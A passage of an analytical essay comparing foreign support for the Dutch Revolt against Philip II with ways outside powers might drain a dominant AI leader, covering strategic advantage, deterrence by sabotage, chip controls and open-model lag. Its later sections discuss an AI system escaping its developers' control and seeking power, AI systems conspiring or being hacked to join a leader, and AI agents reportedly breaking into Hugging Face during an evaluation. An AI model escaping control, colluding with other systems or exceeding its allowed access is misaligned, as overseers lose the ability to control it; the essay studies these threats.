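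All of this takes time, and no sponsor stayed for the whole war. A succession of Spain's enemies gave the Dutch that time: the Ottomans until 1578, England from 1585 to 1604, and France in the 1590s, with French money continuing after France made peace with Spain. The succession had two gaps. Parma reconquered the south during the first, before English troops arrived, and Spinola attacked during the second, in 1605–06. By then the Dutch could survive losing some border towns, but a rebel state that needed another twenty years to reach that point would probably not have survived the first gap.

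## Whether outside powers could drain a dominant AI actor in the same way

Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to give one state, company or AI system enough of a lead to overrule everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), and defined it as advantages sufficient for their holder to "achieve complete world domination". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, quotes this definition.

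An actor that already had such an advantage could defeat a proxy and its sponsor together. Outside powers could only drain a leader earlier, when it frightened them but could not yet defeat them all, as was the case with Philip in the 1580s. The comparison between his wars and a contest over AI is original to this reference.

### Leads and conquests

Bostrom thought a great deal depended on how fast AI improved. If it went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, the leading project would probably complete the transition before its nearest rival had begun it. If the transition took years, several projects might go through it together.

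Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected a slower takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018) he predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year, because slightly weaker AI would already be in use throughout the economy when the strongest systems arrived. In that case, other countries would have some warning and capable AI of their own.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his forecasts of AI progress, was less reassured by gradual change. His *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) describes how small expeditions with a moderate lead in weapons and experience subdued much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred men, but most of the army that took the Aztec capital in 1521 came from his local allies, above all the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs. They had as good a reason as the Dutch to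 fight the dominant power in their region, but by helping Cortés they replaced it with a stronger one.

Forethought describes how a country could dominate others without conquest by using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots that can do nearly all the work people do. The country could use its output to build more of these workers, who would produce more output, so growth would speed up and a larger economy would pull further ahead every year. But the countries left behind could trade with one another and grow as a bloc, so the leader would need to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. Forethought calls its conclusions tentative and notes that most economists do not expect AGI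 to speed up growth by much.

The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which Forethought thinks would be hard. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, and competing American companies would want to sell AI services there. A commenter on the copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* posted to the forum LessWrong disagrees, arguing that once AI systems do the research, no human employee will know the secrets, so leaks and spying will mostly stop. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, provided the others did not attack it or cut off its trade. The essay deliberately does not consider whether other countries would intervene by force, and the war against Philip is relevant to that question.

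### Aid, threats and embargoes

People who write about restraining an AI leader mostly think of deterrence (threatening harm) or denial (withholding something the leader needs). Philip's enemies used both, and they also aided proxies.

| Method | In the war against Spain | Against an AI leader |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy aid | Elizabeth's troops and Henry IV's subsidies for the Dutch | Money, chips or AI models for a weaker party already resisting the leader |
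| Deterrence | Philip III's fear of a French army in Flanders, which discouraged him from punishing Henry for the subsidies | Threats to sabotage the leader's AI projects |
| Denial | Elizabeth's seizure of the pay ships in 1568; the Dutch blockade of Parma's ports | Controls on the export of chips |

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect major powers to deter one another from AI projects that could upset the balance between them. Each power would threaten such projects by its rivals, for instance with cyberattacks, and would hold back knowing that its own were vulnerable. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think this situation may soon exist, but deny that they are advocating attacks.

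*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that deterrence is better than a race, but that deterrence would probably slow AI progress without halting it for good. If the leading projects learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, a missile strike would be the only threat left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

Philip lost money in the Dutch war because he kept deciding to fight. Sabotage would also set back a dominant AI actor, but the loss of a data centre would not result from any such decision, and the actor could respond by guarding the next one better.

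Denial is already in use, mainly by the leader. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and Forethought thinks extending these controls is the most likely way for an American-led bloc to outgrow authoritarian countries. Weaker powers can use denial against the leader only if they supply something it cannot replace quickly. Several countries do, because no single country can make advanced chips alone. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that American chip production depends on.

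The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the computing power that anyone could use to train AI, track chips to check compliance, and ban research that led towards superintelligence. Its drafters admit that the political will for it does not yet exist. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the treaty to a defensive military alliance and gives historical examples of former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. The alliance of 1596 is a less encouraging precedent, because England and France secretly agreed to do less than they had announced, and France made a separate peace after eighteen months.

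### How far ahead the leaders are

AI developers have rarely kept the lead for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of more than fifty tests into a single score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and sixteen more models had taken the lead by June 2026. The median lead in that period was about seven weeks. This count includes cases where a company replaced its own leading model, as OpenAI did when it followed o1-mini with o1 in December 2024. It also includes some leads too small to distinguish from chance.

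A sponsor would be more interested in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because it could give them to a proxy without the leader's permission. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one between January and May 2026. The lag rises to six months if the open model has to outscore the older closed model, rather than come close enough that the difference could be chance. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that leading models have been gaining, according to Epoch AI's trend line.

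Later measurements of the lag are also closer to seven months than four. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The best open model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A September test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly showed a lag of about seven months. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten for earlier open models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 had significantly weaker cyber capabilities than the strongest closed American models.

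The real gap may be larger, because developers can tune their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. A sponsor without its own frontier developer could probably supply a proxy with AI that was six months to a year out of date, whereas English soldiers in the 1580s fought with much the same weapons as Parma's.

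### How much time a drain would buy

The Army of Flanders took about 42 percent of Castile's revenue in the last decade of Philip's reign. If an AI leader lost 42 percent of its resources at once and then grew at the same rate as before, it would have to grow back from 58 percent. That would take log₂(1 ÷ 0.58), or about 0.79, of the time its resources normally took to double. Philip's revenue grew by 3.4 percent a year and so doubled in about 21 years, which means such a loss would have set him back about 16 years. Forethought estimates that physical capital would double in about a year after AGI. At that rate, the same loss would set a leader back only about nine months.

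| Time to double | Delay from losing 42 percent | Delay from losing 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 21 years (Philip's revenue) | 16 years | 11 months |
| 4 years (Christiano's first stage) | 3 years | 2 months |
| 1 year | 9 months | 16 days |
| 1 month | 24 days | Just over a day |

The last column is there because 42 percent is probably far too high for a contest between whole economies. Drelichman and Voth's figures for Philip's debts imply that his revenue was only about 8 percent of Castile's output, so the Army of Flanders cost about 3 percent of that output. A figure nearer 42 percent may suit a company or an AI system, which could put most of its income into growth.

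Nine months would still be valuable if the leader were only six or seven months ahead. But a leader that lost resources would keep its models and most of its researchers, so its lead in capability would shrink by less than nine months. The sponsors would also have to act quickly. Elizabeth's councillors began seriously debating intervention in the autumn of 1584, and she signed the treaty of Nonsuch the following August. In those ten months, the resources of a leader that doubled them yearly would have grown by almost 80 percent.

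A continuing war would do more damage than a single loss. If the war took 42 percent of what the leader would otherwise invest each year, and growth slowed in proportion, the leader's resources would double every 21 months instead of every 12. After three years it would have 3.3 times its original resources instead of eight times.

To have that effect, however, the war's cost would have to grow as fast as the leader's resources. If the cost stayed the same while those resources doubled every year, a burden of 42 percent would fall to 21 percent after one year and about 5 percent after three. Philip's army did become much more expensive, but over decades.

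### A leading state

If the United States led in AI, China would be the most obvious rival to sponsor its opponents. The other sponsors would be middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* shows how far they would be outspent. Private investors put about $286 billion into American AI in 2025. The reported total for China was $12.4 billion, though that omits much of the money the Chinese state directs. Five American companies expected to invest over $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, and no coalition of middle powers could come close to that.

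Philip had about seven times Elizabeth's revenue. If the American advantage over China were 23 to one, Chinese aid would strain the United States more than China only if it cost the United States more than $23 for every dollar China spent. The true ratio is certainly lower, but nobody can work it out from private investment alone.

A proxy is harder to identify than it was for Elizabeth, who found provinces already in revolt against Philip. The nearest equivalent would be a country at war with the leader or one of its allies. A sponsor could supply that country with AI models, chips and drones as well as money. Such a war might absorb troops and political attention without slowing the leader's AI projects. Philip paid for all his wars from the same treasury, so a new front in France took men and money from the Low Countries. But American companies pay for most American AI development, and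 a distant war would affect them only if it raised taxes or interest rates, or took the chips, electricity and engineers they needed.

Free models might drain a leading state more directly. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and customers who use them have less reason to pay American companies. The Chinese companies presumably release them for commercial reasons, but a government that wanted to reduce its rival's income could subsidise more such models quite cheaply. This would be a price war, and if the subsidies stopped, there would be no one like the Dutch to keep fighting.

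In a later newsletter, Forethought advises the middle powers to help the United States stay ahead of China in return for access to the best American AI, and to be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if the United States refuses. They could host data centres for American companies in exchange for guaranteed access. Later they might demand "kill switches" that would let them disable American data centres if the United States broke its promise. Forethought does not recommend that they build their own frontier models, because it thinks they could hardly catch up.

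This plan combines denial and deterrence, and it puts the middle powers in a position more like the States General's than Elizabeth's. But the States' bargaining position improved as Dutch taxes rose, whereas Forethought expects the middle powers' position to worsen with every delay, as the United States pulls further ahead.

Some more ambitious proposals would have the middle powers jointly prevent any country, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. The leader could try to break up such a coalition by offering each member separate terms. Philip got Henry IV out of the war in 1598 by giving back Calais, although Henry had promised Elizabeth not to make peace without her.

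### A leading company

A company has no army and operates under a government's laws. Rival companies or foreign states could drain it by sponsoring smaller developers, which would force it to lower its prices, raise salaries, fight lawsuits and pay more for chips. Its own government would have little need for a proxy, since it could regulate the company, tax it or take it over.

Forethought nevertheless thinks it conceivable, though unlikely, that a company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first have to establish a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by buying up most of the computing power or sabotaging its competitors. It would then need to build up more factories, robots and other physical capital than everyone else combined before a competitor caught up. In the essay's example, the company starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months to exceed the $400 trillion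 owned by the rest of the world. It would end with $512 trillion if its capital doubled every month, but only about $1.7 trillion if it doubled every year. In a later note, Forethought considers sufficiently fast doubling more plausible if AI had first greatly accelerated its own development.

In this example, if the company lost 42 percent of its capital at any point in the nine months, it would finish with about $297 trillion, too little to overtake the rest of the world. It would need only another two weeks to do so, so the delay would matter only if a competitor caught up in time.

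The company's creditors might stop it sooner. Philip could be solvent and still unable to pay his troops, because the cities in the Cortes limited how much long-term debt he could issue. Similarly, a company that built data centres with borrowed money might have to stop building if a price war or a lawsuit frightened its lenders, even if the business was still worth far more than it owed. A company that paid for them out of profits would be safer.

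Opponents of a dominant AI actor would have trouble equipping a proxy. According to an April 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, five companies that run very large data centres own over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A sponsor without their cooperation would have to equip its proxy from the remainder.

A proxy might still use weaker AI to defend itself. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because extortionists can change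 their methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own. Either way, the episode concerns only the defender's survival. A proxy that can survive with few resources gives its sponsor more time, but the attacker loses little unless it keeps spending heavily on attacks.

### An AI system with aims of its own

If an AI system escaped its developers' control and began to seek power, almost every government and company would have a reason to sponsor resistance to it. The system would need computing power, money, and people or other AI systems to work for it, and at first others would control most of these. Governments would therefore start by trying to shut down its computers and freeze its accounts. They would need a war of attrition only if that failed, and by then the system might be growing quickly.

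Outside powers could use people living in places the dominant system controlled, or other AI systems, as proxies. People would have a motive to resist but might be too slow to compete. Other AI systems might be fast enough, but their sponsors could not assume they would want to resist. The towns of Holland fought Philip after the massacre at Naarden because they feared his soldiers more than a siege. An AI proxy might have no comparable reason to prefer its human sponsors to the dominant system.

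K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, was optimistic about this problem. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed using powerful AI as a set of separate services, with some systems checking the work of others. He argued that systems with different designs, information and tasks would find it hard to conspire, especially if people restricted communication between them.

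One reply is that the leader would bargain too. Parma won back the Walloon nobles by offering them what they wanted, and a powerful AI system could make offers to its opponents' systems. It might also be able to hack or retrain those systems without offering anything.

The attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence on whether systems built by competitors would join a common enemy, because the agents involved all came from OpenAI.

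Loyal AI proxies would also be expensive. The Dutch paid for most of their own war, but a sponsor would have to pay for all of an AI proxy's chips and electricity unless the proxy could earn money and control its own computers. A proxy that could do both could also ignore its sponsor, as the Dutch increasingly did, and the sponsor would then have a second independent AI system to worry about.

### The case for trying it, and the replies

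The case for supporting a proxy is strongest when the leader is only just ahead of everyone else combined. In Forethought's model, a country can outgrow the rest only if it has more than half of world output. If a leader with 60 percent lost 42 percent of its output and nobody else lost anything, its share would drop to about 47 percent. The same loss would push any leader that started below about 63 percent under half. If the others traded with one another and shared the technology, they would then form the larger and faster-growing bloc. Rapid growth would help them, because even a short interruption could change which side pulled ahead.

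A strong power can also do badly without becoming poor, as the Army of Flanders did once Philip had it fighting England and France as well as the Dutch. A dominant AI actor could similarly have plenty of money but too few secure data centres or trusted engineers, or too little time for its leaders to think. Its opponents could use the respite to catch up technically, as the Dutch used the 1590s to fortify their frontier and raise more taxes.

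Whether a war could push a leader below half of world output depends mostly on how much the leader loses. The Army of Flanders cost Castile 3 percent of its output, and a loss of that size would push a leader below half only if it started within one percentage point of that mark. The war would also strain the leader's opponents. The Dutch paid more tax per head than the Castilians did, and Elizabeth had to borrow. If both sides lost the same share of their output, the leader's share of the world total would not change.

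The leader might also decline to fight. Philip kept spending because he would not allow heresy in provinces he regarded as his own. A country that was outgrowing the rest of the world through trade and investment would have no rebellious province to reconquer. It could ignore the proxy for a few years and deal with it later, from a much stronger position. Ideology or fear of losing face could make a modern government as stubborn as Philip, but a sponsor could exploit this only if the government were already committed to an expensive war.

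Finally, a leader under attack might rush its AI development. The defeat of 1588 led Philip to build a better navy, and a state or company that felt its lead slipping could cut short its safety tests or hand more decisions to AI systems it did not fully understand. *Against racing to AGI* points out that mutual deterrence slows both sides, while the aim in a race is to slow the other side. Proxy aid shares the aim of a race, since it would leave the sponsor free to keep developing AI at full speed, and the leader would have strong reason to do the same.
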